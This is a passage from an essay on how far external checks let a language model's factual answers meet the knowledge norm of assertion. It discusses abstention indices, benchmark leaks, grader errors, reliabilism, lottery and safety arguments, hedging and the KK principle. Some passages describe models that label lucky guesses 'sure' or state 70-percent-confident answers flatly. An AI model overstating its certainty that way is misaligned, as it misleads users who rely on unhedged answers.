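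Measuring the two probabilities directly would take many responses to every question. Pan and colleagues instead ask each question once, allowing the model to refuse, and then repeat the refused questions with instructions that require an answer. For example, the system in the first section's table of replies answered 80 of 100 questions and got 14 of them wrong. It would have got 15 of the other 20 wrong. Its refusals therefore prevented 15 of 29 possible errors, whereas refusing 20 questions at random would have prevented about 6.

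To turn these counts into an index, the researchers treat refusing and being wrong as the results of two hidden quantities that each cross a threshold. They assume that the two quantities follow a joint bell curve, and find the correlation ρ that makes the observed counts most likely. In this example, ρ is about 0.76. The index is then

(6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

or about 0.74.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the index is independent of caution. They gave five models the same short factual questions under four sets of instructions that encouraged refusal to different degrees. The index varied by an average of 9 percent around its mean, compared with 19 percent for the share of answers given that were right and 31 percent for accuracy. Gemma-3-12B was the exception, with an index that varied by 23 percent. The index also agreed well with a slower method that sampled 100 responses to each question.

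Across 16 models, differences in accuracy accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the index, so knowing more facts did not guarantee better judgment. Claude models had the highest values, while the Gemini and GPT-4.1 models did worse than their accuracy would predict. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how Carbon and Opus 5.5 would compare.

The index ranks models less consistently than accuracy does. On a scale where 1 means every test ranks the models identically and random rankings would score about 0.25, the index scored 0.47 and accuracy scored 0.87. After the researchers removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, the index was the most consistent of the measures they compared, but it still scored only 0.49.

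Like good calibration, a high index is not evidence of introspection. It also doesn't measure how many false answers users receive, since a model may rank questions well but refuse so few that it still makes many errors. The index is therefore more useful to a developer, who can make such a model more cautious, than to a user who can't change it.

### Whether models have seen the questions

If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well without being reliable on other questions. Jackson and colleagues therefore published only 600 of the original 6,000 questions, enough for developers to estimate a model's overall performance but not its performance on a single topic.

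Version 1.1 has a new public set. When this version launched, Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. A model that had memorized the public answers should have scored higher on them.

The average difference is better evidence against widespread memorization than the correlation, which would be just as high if every model had gained 10 points on the public questions. But the average could still miss memorization by a single model, because a gain of about 17 points by one of the 86 models would raise it by only 0.2. The models also had little time to learn the new public questions. The comparison mainly shows that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole test. Repeating it for each new model would be a better way to detect leaks.

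Keeping questions private has limits too. To test a commercial model, an auditor usually has to send the questions to the company's servers. She then depends on the company not to use them, or has to replace them regularly.

### Mistakes by the grader

An audit can't be more accurate than its grading, and the AA-Omniscience grader must follow difficult rules. The instructions published in 2025 require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but in one example the grader has to accept a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73. In another example, about which version of a software library introduced a feature, the reference answer is "1.5.0" and the grader has to mark "1.5" as incorrect, although the explanation describes it as "correct but incomplete".

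Small grading errors matter most for the most reliable systems. Suppose the grader marks 1 percent of Carbon's right answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. That adds about 0.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon's measured total is only 4.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, so about one in eight of its apparent errors would be grading mistakes. The true share of its answers that are wrong would be 6.3 percent instead of 7.2 percent. The same rate of grading mistakes would hardly change the figure for a model that is wrong half the time.

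Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the original grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did, including GPT-5. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, again citing strong agreement with human judgment. The firm changed the graders of two other tests at the same time, and most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point. Scores on AA-Omniscience may have changed more, since it was only one part of the index.

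### Test questions and users' questions

Carbon's 7 percent applies to difficult questions with short, fixed answers, which the model had to answer from memory. Many users ask easier questions and let the chatbot search the web, so they may see fewer errors. Users who ask about recent events or leave out details that the answer depends on may see more. The test is also entirely in English and relies heavily on American and British sources.

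A model's average score over 42 topics is a poor guide to its performance on any one of them. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and the sciences. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from the health results than from the overall ranking, and even more from testing models on a sample of questions its own staff ask.

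For example, the rules for how to vote vary from place to place and can change between elections, so a chatbot that scores high on expert facts could still get them wrong. To inform voters, an auditor would have to ask about the voting rules in many places and compare the answers with the current ones.

She would also have to test the version that voters use, with the same settings and search tools. A chatbot on a company's website may search the web before it answers, which AA-Omniscience doesn't allow. Her results would apply only to the version she tested, so she would have to repeat the test when the company changed it.

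## Whether a reliably checked answer counts as knowledge

An audit counts lucky guesses as right answers, but the knowledge norm rules out asserting them. Suppose a system has done well in every outside check and now answers a new question correctly. Whether that answer is knowledge is a separate question from whether the system can tell that it is.

### Reliability without insight

The theory most favourable to external validation is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. He noticed that perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, while guesswork and wishful thinking often produce false ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high share of true beliefs. He left the exact share unspecified, but it can be less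 than 100 percent and must be well above 50.

In a note published in 1931, after his death, Frank Ramsey wrote that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and produced by a reliable process. David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. A thermometer doesn't understand why it is accurate. Its maker tests it against known temperatures and discards it if the readings are off. A developer who tests a model on held-out questions does much the same, and on a simple reliabilist view it doesn't matter that the model doesn't understand the test.

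Laurence BonJour objected to this view with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. When this power leads Norman to believe that the President is in New York, his belief comes from a reliable process, but it seemed unjustified to BonJour. Goldman later replied that people judge a belief by whether its source resembles processes they have found reliable or ones they distrust, such as clairvoyance. This explains why Norman's belief seems unjustified but does not settle whether it is. If Goldman is right about how people judge, a published audit gives them a reason to treat a system's answers as coming from a reliable source.

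### What takes the place of belief

Reliabilism is a theory about beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether a language model has any. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, used a model's confidence as its degree of belief. They measured confidence by the percentage the model stated, the probabilities of its words, and the agreement between samples. In one test, they gave models explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. On science questions, these explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67 to 85 percent, while its stated confidence stayed at about 84 percent. By the other two measures, the models' confidence rose slightly, as it did when the evidence was sound. Confidence may indicate how strongly a model favours an answer, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer has a good basis.

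DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that models have beliefs or intentions. He still treats their answers as claims to knowledge, because users take them that way, and asks whether the wording is stronger than the system's evidence supports. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) also drops belief and assigns "warrant", a degree of support, to the recommendation itself. In the philosophical account it adapts, enough warrant together with truth makes knowledge, but the paper does not extend this claim to recommendations.

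If knowledge requires belief and models have no beliefs, then models know nothing, and no outside check can make their assertions meet the knowledge norm. But users do have beliefs. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends a reliabilism for algorithms, on which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if most of that algorithm's outputs are true. We can therefore ask whether a person who believed an answer because the system gave it would know it, without first settling whether the model believes anything.

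The basis for the system's answer can include more than the model. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) treats a model and the documents, tools, checkers and reviewers that work with it as one "arrangement", which need not itself be a thinker. On this view, a search that corrects a draft is part of how the system arrived at its answer.

### The lottery objection

Suppose someone holds one of 20 million tickets in a lottery with a single winner. The winner has been drawn, but she hasn't heard the result. In *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, DeRose (1996) observes that she doesn't seem to know that her ticket lost, and that it seems wrong for her to say flatly that it did. In *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, Hinchman (2013) counts such cases among the apparent evidence for the knowledge norm, because the assertion seems improper exactly where knowledge seems to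 be missing.

In the earlier example, a threshold let through 600 answers, of which 18 were wrong. If we know only that an answer is one of the 600, it has a 97 percent chance of being right. A ticket in a lottery with 600 tickets and 18 prizes has the same chance of losing, but its holder shouldn't say flatly on those odds alone that it lost. A stricter threshold wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the holder shouldn't say so even if the odds against winning were 20 million to one.

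Probability alone can't determine what people are willing to assert, though, because they assert things that are less probable than losing the lottery. DeRose's other example is a reader who learns from the morning paper that the Chicago Bulls won last night. A newspaper is more likely to print the wrong score than a lottery ticket is to win. Yet if someone asks whether the Bulls won, "Yes, they did" seems fine, and adding "probably" seems unnecessary.

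DeRose then combines the two cases. Suppose a newspaper adopts a printing process that is more accurate overall but causes one of the more than a million copies in each edition to report every winner as a loser. Readers who know this would still say that the Bulls won, and would still seem to know it, although they wouldn't seem to know that their own copy isn't the faulty one. A known error rate therefore doesn't necessarily rule out knowledge, and the 18 wrong answers don't by themselves prevent the other 582 from being known.

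DeRose explains the difference by asking what the person would have believed if the claim had been false. The ticket holder would have believed she had lost even if she had won, because the odds would have been the same. The newspaper reader would probably not have believed the Bulls had won if they had lost, because the paper would have printed a different score.

The same question separates some of the 600 answers from others. Suppose a model learned the date of a treaty from hundreds of books. If the treaty had been signed in another year, the books would have given that year and the model would probably have learned it, so its answer depends on the specific fact. Now suppose another answer is a guess that passed only because the model usually does well on that subject. As with the lottery ticket, the guess would have been the same whatever the fact was, and the only reason to trust it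 is the good record of similar answers.

The number of errors gives a rough idea of how many of the 600 answers were right by luck. If all 18 wrong answers were blind guesses among four options, the model probably made about 24 such guesses, since three in four would be wrong, and got about 6 of them right. If the questions asked for birthdays, 18 wrong guesses would imply hardly any lucky ones. Educated guesses are harder to count, because a model that always picks the more plausible of two names may be right most of the time without knowing any of the answers.

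People's judgments about lotteries are also hard to fit together. DeRose notes that someone deep in debt can properly say she won't be able to repay a loan this year, although that is true only if she hasn't just won the lottery. Hawthorne devoted a book to the puzzle that we don't think we know a ticket will lose, but we do think we know things that imply it. The objection is still a good reason to doubt that a 97 percent success rate is enough for knowledge, but it depends on judgments that no theory has easily reconciled.

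### Could the answer easily have been wrong?

DeRose uses his test to explain why people deny knowledge, not to define knowledge. Treated as a strict requirement for knowledge, which philosophers call sensitivity, the test excludes too much. Pritchard (2012), in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, describes Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed. Moments later, he believes that the bag is in the basement. He seems to know this, but he would have believed it even if the bag had snagged on the way down.

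Pritchard prefers a condition called safety. A true belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given the basis on which the person formed it. Ernie's belief is safe because nothing was close to going wrong. "Easily" refers to how much would have had to be different, not to probability. A losing lottery ticket would have won if a few coloured balls had fallen differently. For a reliable newspaper to print the wrong result, someone has to make a mistake and several careful editors have to miss it. So someone who reads the result in the newspaper can know that her ticket lost, while someone who relies on the odds cannot, even though a misprint is more likely than a winning ticket.

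Safety also explains why some well-supported true beliefs are not knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* discusses an example from Bertrand Russell in which someone looks at a clock at noon and correctly believes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If she had looked a few minutes later, she would have formed a false belief by the same method.

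Philosophers disagree about how strict the safety condition should be. Williamson allows no error in any similar case, while Pritchard allows a few errors in cases that are less close. Both treat safety as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. Goldman's later work draws a related distinction between global and local reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1986 account of knowledge requires a process to work well both across its many uses (global reliability) and in situations like the present one (local reliability). A 97 percent success rate on held-out questions is evidence only of global reliability.

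The definition needs a small extension for language models. A person's birthday could not easily have been different, so a model that guesses it correctly has, in a sense, given an answer that could not easily have been false. A similar problem arises in mathematics, where truths could not have been false at all. Pritchard handles it by also asking whether the same method could easily have led to a different, false belief. A model that guesses birthdays could easily have produced another date, so its correct guess fails this extra test.

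### Four correct answers

If a model says that Obama was born in Honolulu however the question is phrased, its answer looks safe, because many independent texts agree on the fact and the model reproduces it consistently. But a correct birthplace is unsafe if it comes from a loose association. A model that names the city where a politician made her career will be right when she happened to be born there, but it will be wrong about similar politicians, as when it says Obama was born in Chicago.

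Refusal-aware tuning can attach "I am sure" to a lucky guess, because the label depends only on whether the answer matched the reference. Adding the label doesn't change how the model arrived at the answer. If the model could easily have given a different answer on another attempt, its answer is unsafe in the epistemological sense.

A system whose answer is supported by a retrieved document resembles the newspaper reader. If a reliable page gives 2001 as the year the British Railways Board ceased to exist, and the system would have given another year if the page had, the answer is a good candidate for knowledge. It can still be right by luck. Suppose an old page names a town's mayor, who has since lost office and won it back. As with Russell's stopped clock, the answer is right today, but the same page would have misled a user who asked while the mayor was out of office.

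Whether a correct answer just above the threshold is safe depends on where its score comes from. Suppose the score is agreement between samples, the threshold is seven matches out of ten, and eight match. If the system had drafted one of the less common answers instead, few samples would have agreed with it and the system would have abstained. The correct answer can still be safe, because safety rules out only false beliefs in nearby cases, not abstentions. But suppose the score mainly reflects how familiar the subject is. Then a different, wrong draft could have received the same score and passed, so the correct answer was not safe. Answers that barely pass also tend to be wrong more often than average. In the earlier example, the error rate was 4 percent for scores between 0.8 and 0.9, but 2 percent for higher scores.

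A threshold can therefore help to produce knowledge, as well as good average accuracy, if it makes the model abstain in similar cases where it would otherwise be wrong. A developer can look for signs of this by rewording the question, sampling again, or changing the date in a retrieved document. If the model gives the same right answer or abstains after rewording and resampling, and its answer changes when the document does, the original answer is less likely to have been right by luck.

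A wrong explanation is only weak evidence that a correct answer was lucky. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes cases in which a model acted correctly but explained its action incorrectly, and treats them as luck instead of knowledge. But a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Similarly, a person can reliably recognise a face and be wrong about which features she used.

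The safety condition has critics too. Zhao and Baumann, in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, argue that safety accounts have not managed to exclude lottery beliefs from knowledge without also excluding ordinary knowledge like Ernie's. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues that Pritchard's notion of what could easily have happened has no advantage over probability. There is also no agreed measure of closeness, so the four verdicts are reasonable judgments, and a developer can't calculate safety the way she can calculate selective risk.

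### Reliable at what?

Success rates apply to kinds of process, and the process behind any one answer falls under many kinds. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The events that led to her belief happened only once, so they have no success rate of their own. They can be described as seeing something, as identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. People are generally bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions, but Smith is looking through glass. A reliabilist has to specify which description counts before applying the theory to Smith's belief.

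Conee and Feldman require a principled rule for choosing the category, one that fits sensible judgments about which beliefs are justified and does not implicitly rely on the idea of good evidence. Everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad, because a quick glance is enough to learn that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't settle the choice, because the same event is an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process. Conee and Feldman also reject choosing the category by context, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

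A developer faces the same problem when she chooses the questions on which to set a threshold. Suppose a correct answer about a drug has just passed the threshold. In the earlier examples, 75 percent of all the model's drafts were right, compared with 97 percent of the drafts that passed and only 80 percent of the medical drafts that passed. The answer belongs to all three classes. Narrowing the class eventually stops helping, because a class containing only this answer has a success rate of 100 percent, and so would a class containing only a lucky guess.

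It is also unclear whether the threshold is part of the process. The threshold doesn't change how the model drafts answers, so a critic could argue that the drug answer came from a process that is right 75 percent of the time. A defender could reply that we trust a careful witness partly because she keeps quiet about what she didn't see clearly. This reply is stronger if the score depends on the particular draft rather than only on its subject.

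The developer has an easier task than the reliabilist, who needs the one description that determines whether this answer is justified. The developer can name the population she tested and report a rate for it without claiming that her description is the only correct one.

Reynolds suggests fixing the description in advance by listing the records, tools and checks that a system uses. For a system that looks up guidelines, "answers medical questions from current guidelines" is a better description than "answers medical questions reliably", which wrongly suggests that the system can also answer questions that need a new measurement of the patient. He would judge such descriptions by whether they predict performance on new combinations of tasks and tools. This is a sensible way to choose test questions, but predicting performance well may not settle what counts as knowledge.

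Bishop, in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that every plausible theory of justification, not just reliabilism, faces some version of the generality problem, because people who reflect on their own track record also have to choose how to describe the method they used. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes this. If Bishop is right, the problem is no special reason to reject reliabilism, but the question of which success rate matters remains open.

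### Less demanding norms

The problems with luck matter less if assertion requires less than knowledge. Under the truth norm, which Weiner and Whiting defend, a speaker may assert whatever is true. Weiner points to predictions that seem proper although nobody yet knows whether they will come true. All 582 right answers would meet this norm, including the lucky ones. So would a ticket holder's claim that her ticket lost, if it did lose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weiner uses general principles of conversation to explain why that claim sounds odd.

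Smith (2022) contrasts the knowledge norm with a justified belief account, on which speakers must assert only what they justifiably believe. If reliability is enough for justification, all 600 answers might meet this standard, including the 18 wrong ones. Defenders of the knowledge norm hold that a speaker who has good reasons for a false claim still breaks the rule but has an excuse. Other norms require only that a claim be credible or reasonable to believe, and Lackey's doesn't require the speaker to believe it.

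Sanford Goldberg holds that the standard also depends on what the participants in a conversation can reasonably expect of each other, given their need for information and the quality of the information available. Knowledge may be the usual requirement, but justified belief can sometimes be enough. A developer who accepted this would need stronger support for an unhedged answer about medication than for one about film trivia.

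Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) go much further in *Assertion is Weak*, arguing that a speaker can sometimes properly assert something she considers less than 50 percent likely. In one example, Claire has 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Asked who will win, a colleague says, "It'll be Claire." Claire has only a one in four chance, but no one else has a better chance. In another example, a game-show contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. The host tells her to guess, and she says that it began in 1760.

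One reply is that these statements are predictions and guesses, which follow weaker rules than assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that this merely defines assertion as speech that follows the stronger rules, unless someone can distinguish it from predictions and guesses without mentioning those rules. They add that the usual evidence for the knowledge norm comes from everyday speech, so its defenders can't ignore everyday speech that counts against it. In their view, speakers should say what they believe, and belief involves a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

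Mandelkern and Dorst's examples show that a declarative sentence doesn't always present its content as known. But the colleague's listeners know that nobody can be sure who will win, and the contestant has just admitted that she is guessing. Mandelkern and Dorst say that standards tend to be lower when everyone understands that little certainty is available. Someone who asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a drug doesn't have that understanding, and she has no way to tell from a flat answer that it is a guess. The game show is more like a test with right-or-wrong grading, where everyone expects a guess and a wrong one isn't penalized.

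The table shows how much each outside check helps a system meet three of these norms, assuming that reliability is enough for justification and that something can stand in for belief.

| Method | Truth | Justified belief | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correctness labels | Usually fewer false answers, with no guaranteed limit | Met on subjects where the tuned model is reliable | Met by firmly recalled facts, but not by guesses labelled "sure" |
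| Penalty for wrong answers | Usually fewer false answers, with no guaranteed limit | Met if training achieves high accuracy | Met by firmly recalled facts; the reward is the same for a lucky guess |
| Threshold on held-out questions | Limits the share of false answers to similar questions | Met if the tested questions are the relevant ones | Met only if the answer has a specific basis or nearby errors become abstentions |
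| Check against retrieved sources | Broken when a false source or a faulty check lets an error through | Met if the sources and the checker are reliable | Met if the source is reliable and the answer depends on what it says |
| Accuracy audit | Measures how often the system breaks the norm | Provides evidence of reliability | Does not separate known answers from lucky ones |

Retrieval comes closest to meeting the knowledge norm because it connects the particular answer to evidence about it. According to Reynolds, training can preserve the effects of corrections that people made to earlier texts, but only a live source lets a new fact change the current answer. A model without search may know when an old treaty was signed, but if it correctly names today's mayor, it may be right only because nobody has replaced her since it was trained.

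### Hedged answers

A speaker who doesn't know something can often make a weaker claim that she does know. DeRose notes that the ticket holder may properly say that her ticket is probably a loser. Benton and van Elswyk (2020) point out in *Hedged Assertion* that "probably" has two uses. If the question is who probably left the party, "Jane probably left" is an ordinary assertion about a likelihood. If the question is who left, the same sentence puts forward the claim that Jane left, but with less commitment, and the hedge conveys that the speaker doesn't know she did.

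A system can make a claim about likelihood explicit, for example by adding to an answer that more than nine in ten of its answers with similar scores are right. The held-out results strongly support this claim. If one in ten such answers were wrong, the chance of finding 18 or fewer errors among 600 would be less than one in a billion. The claim is about the whole group, so it would still be true if this particular answer were wrong. "Exactly 97 percent" would be harder to know, because another sample could easily have given a slightly different figure.

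This knowledge also rests on odds, since the 600 answers might have been an unusually lucky sample. But if that possibility ruled out knowledge, nobody could know from trials that a medicine usually works. The lottery objection is much more convincing against a flat claim that one ticket will lose than against a claim about how often tickets lose.

Using a group's accuracy as the chance that a single answer is right raises the generality problem again. If 97 percent of all the answers that passed were right, but only 80 percent of the medical ones were, then 97 percent may be a poor estimate for a medical answer. A developer should base the percentage on the narrowest relevant group for which she has enough data, and tell users what the group is.

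Some philosophers, including Sarah Moss in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, think that a claim about the probability of a single event can be knowledge. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that Moss treats what people believe and assert as conditions on probabilities, with ordinary factual claims as a simple case. MacFarlane notes that such a view needs its own way of excluding luck. A system that attaches "60 percent" to every answer may be right 60 percent of the time only because of the questions it happens to receive. The figure would be wrong for slightly harder questions, so it is doubtful that such percentages express knowledge.

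A hedge works only if the user sees it. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70 percent confident about each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but states them all flatly. The model is perfectly calibrated but still misleads anyone who takes the answers at face value. He suggests that a model state an answer flatly only when its confidence is above 90 percent. That would help, but the lottery objection still applies to those answers if confidence is their only support. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a hedge changes what a listener is entitled to believe and also reduces the speaker's responsibility. A user who reads "probably 1848" has reason to think the date likely, but should check it before relying on it for something important.

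Adding "probably" to every answer would suggest doubts that nobody has, as in "Paris is probably the capital of France", and would leave users unable to tell a well-supported answer from a guess. For retrieved answers, the software can record whether the checker found support and omit the hedge only when it did. For answers from memory, it could ask the model the question again in different words and state a likelihood if the answers disagree, although this would miss a false association that produces the same error every time.

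## Whether the speaker itself must know that it knows

Suppose a system correctly answers that the British Railways Board ceased to exist in 2001, and that this answer is safe and counts as knowledge. But the system can't distinguish this answer from its mistakes. It answers this question, and abstains on similar ones it would get wrong, only because its developer tuned it on correctness labels and set a threshold. Has the system met the knowledge norm?

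As worded, the knowledge norm requires only that a speaker know what it asserts. A system that can't tell whether it knows the answer can therefore still satisfy the norm, provided that something can stand in for belief. The KK principle, however, holds that whoever knows something is also in a position to know that she knows it. If that is right, a system with no way of telling whether it knows the answer doesn't know it, and outside checks can't change that.

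### Mr Magoo and the tree

A small child can know where the biscuits are without any idea of what knowledge is. Defenders of the KK principle can allow for this by restricting it to people who can think about what they know. Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* applies even to this restricted principle.

He imagines the short-sighted Mr Magoo looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches (about 17 metres) tall. Magoo can see roughly how tall the tree is but can't judge its height to the nearest inch, and he knows this about himself. Suppose that the KK principle holds and that Magoo works out everything that follows from what he knows.

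1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. He also knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it wasn't 0 inches tall, because he can't distinguish heights an inch apart.
4. From steps 2 and 3 he can deduce, and so come to know, that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
5. The same reasoning takes him from 1 inch to 2, from 2 to 3, and finally to knowing that the tree is not 666 inches tall.

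But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson rejects the KK principle because the argument otherwise assumes only that Magoo's eyesight is imperfect, that he knows it is, and that people can learn things by deduction. Defenders of the principle can reply that Magoo may not know every one of these claims about his eyesight, or that tiny risks of error add up over hundreds of deductions.

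Williamson's explanation is that knowledge needs a margin for error, and that knowing that one knows needs a wider one. Suppose Magoo's judgments can be up to 50 inches out. He knows that a tree is taller than 500 inches only if it is taller than 550, because otherwise he could easily have believed the same of a tree below 500. He knows that he knows this only if the tree is taller than 600. If it is 580 inches tall, he knows that it is over 500 but does not know that he knows.

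Someone with a tape measure could find out that the tree is 580 inches tall and that Magoo's judgments are never more than 50 inches out, and conclude that he knows. Similarly, a developer with an answer key and a list of reworded questions may be able to establish that a model's answer is right and stable, even though the model cannot establish this itself.

The weak and mixed evidence on introspection counts directly against saying that a model knows something if the KK principle is true, but is no objection if Williamson is right.

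### Proper and responsible assertion

DeRose accepts the knowledge norm but thinks a speaker can also go wrong in another way. A speaker's assertion is proper in the primary sense if she knows what she asserts. Whether it is also proper in a secondary sense, or responsibly made, depends on her reasons for thinking that she knows. In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben describes meeting the secondary standard as having evidence that one's assertion is proper in the primary sense. An assertion can meet either standard without meeting the other.

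| | Good reason to think she knows | No good reason to think she knows |
|---|---|---|
| **She knows** | She reads a departure time from the current timetable and repeats it | She gives a date that she learned well at school but is convinced she is guessing |
| **She doesn't know** | She says there is snow outside after seeing a film crew's foam | She makes up a date |

Philosophers disagree about whether the woman who thinks she is guessing knows the date. If she does, stating it without hedging is proper but irresponsible. The model in the railway example is in much the same position. Asserting responsibly therefore requires self-knowledge, even though the wording of the norm leaves it out.

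To assert something responsibly, a speaker should need good reason to think that she knows it. This is a more workable standard than requiring her to know that she knows, because one could then also require her to know that she knows that she knows, and so on. In the tree example, each new level would require another 50 inches of height, and soon hardly anyone could responsibly assert anything.

The reason can also come from test results rather than introspection. A wine taster may feel equally sure of all her guesses and learn only from blind tests that she can recognize Riesling but not Chardonnay. After that, she can responsibly identify a wine as Riesling. Similarly, a developer could give a model evidence of its own reliability on each subject by putting its test results in the system prompt. The model might not act on that evidence, since the models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested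 hardly changed their behavior when the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer.

A developer can apply a threshold without involving the model, but then only she has good reason to think the system's answers are right, because the model never receives the evidence. Her tests count lucky guesses as successes, so they are better evidence that the answers are correct than that the system knows them.

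### A teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches

The knowledge norm might be wrong to require that speakers themselves know what they assert. Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a devout teacher who has believed in creationism since childhood. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it.

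Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. Stella seems to speak properly, but if knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know what she says. Lackey concludes that a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it, whether or not she does. Willard-Kyle notes in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion* that Lackey's full norm also requires the speaker to assert it at least partly because it is reasonable to believe.

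Lackey's norm has trouble with lotteries because it would let a ticket holder assert that the ticket lost, which the long odds make reasonable to believe. Lackey therefore adds a separate rule against assertions that are likely to mislead. Willard-Kyle asks why saying the ticket lost would mislead anybody, unless listeners already expect speakers to be in a position to know what they assert.

Turri, in *Selfless Assertions*, tested whether ordinary readers see such cases as Lackey does. His version of Stella's story did not say outright that she lacked the belief. Of 150 participants, 87 percent agreed that she should tell the children that humans evolved, but 81 percent also agreed that "at least on some level" she believed, knew or recognised it. He found the same pattern with Lackey's story of Sebastian, a doctor who begins to doubt vaccines after his daughter's autism diagnosis but still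 tells parents, correctly, that vaccines don't cause autism. Even when the story stated that Sebastian did not believe this, 80 percent of 50 participants said that on some level he did, and 74 percent said that he knew it.

Turri concludes that these cases support the knowledge norm, since people approve of the assertions and also credit the speakers with knowledge. Tebben objects that the participants were judging a different case. Lackey stipulates that her speakers lack the belief, but three of Turri's four experiments left out this stipulation, and in the fourth most participants rejected it. The phrase "at least on some level" also made it easier for participants to agree. In an experiment on Sebastian that omitted the phrase, agreement that he believed or knew fell from 89 to 73 percent.

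The experiments are better evidence about listeners. Turri cites earlier findings that people treat an assertion as a strong sign that the speaker believes it, sometimes stronger than everything else the speaker does. If people attribute to Sebastian a belief that he explicitly lacks in the story, many will probably attribute beliefs to a chatbot too, whatever its developer tells them about how it works.

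Another way to save the knowledge norm is to say that Stella speaks for the educational establishment, which does know that humans evolved. Sosa argues this, and Turri has suggested it. Willard-Kyle responds with a version of the Sebastian case in which Sebastian isn't a doctor but has studied the evidence, and reassures two parents he overhears in the street. His assertion still seems fine, even though he represents no institution.

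Ivan Milić suggests instead that Stella asserts something weaker, that according to the best available evidence humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and she does believe that. If a chatbot's answers carried a similar unstated qualification, such as "according to my training and checks", the knowledge norm would be much easier to meet. But Tebben argues that if Stella's own children challenged her, she would have to defend the claim about human origins, not just the claim about the evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose also wants to know the dose, so a developer who intends a qualification should have the system state it.

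### Knowledge without belief

Tebben accepts that Stella lacks the belief but argues that she knows anyway. In his view, knowledge requires commitment instead of belief. A commitment is a standing that a person takes on, like the obligation to pay that comes with using a credit card, rather than a state of mind. Someone committed to a claim must reason and act as though it is true, and the usual way to become committed is to assert it. By telling her class that humans evolved, Stella commits herself to a truth for which she has good evidence, and so she knows it. A speaker who asserts something against all the evidence takes on the commitment without gaining knowledge.

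Tebben argues that knowledge doesn't require belief, because scientists might one day discover that there are no psychological states such as beliefs. If people could know this, they could know something without believing it. A critic can reply that this argument assumes its conclusion. If knowledge does require belief, nobody in a world without beliefs could know anything, including that there are no beliefs.

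Tebben's view would let a model know things without believing them, but only if it can take on commitments. Within a conversation, a chatbot can behave as though it has, by defending an answer, giving reasons, and retracting the answer when a user shows that it is wrong. But it may give the next user the opposite answer, and it isn't clear that anyone could hold it to the first. A commitment has to belong to someone, and the obvious candidate is the company behind the chatbot.

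Willard-Kyle keeps belief as a condition of knowledge but relaxes the norm of assertion, so that a speaker should assert only what she is in a position to know. He describes this as roughly "knowledge minus belief". A hypochondriac whose tests all come back clear is in a position to know that he doesn't have flu, even if he can't believe it. To apply the norm, we ask whether someone with the speaker's access to the evidence could know the claim, ignoring most other facts about the speaker's psychology.

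This norm gives the right result for lotteries, because nobody could know from the odds alone that a ticket lost. It also handles "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", since no speaker could know both halves at once. Stella is a harder case, because Willard-Kyle doubts that she is in a position to know that humans evolved, given her religious background beliefs. He relies on Sebastian instead.

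If a model has retrieved a reliable page that gives 2001 as the year the board was abolished, it seems to be in a position to know the year, as this norm requires, because a person with that page in front of her could know it. Being able to search without having done so isn't enough. Willard-Kyle holds that being able to look up the capital of Estonia doesn't put a person in a position to know it, because she would still need to inquire.

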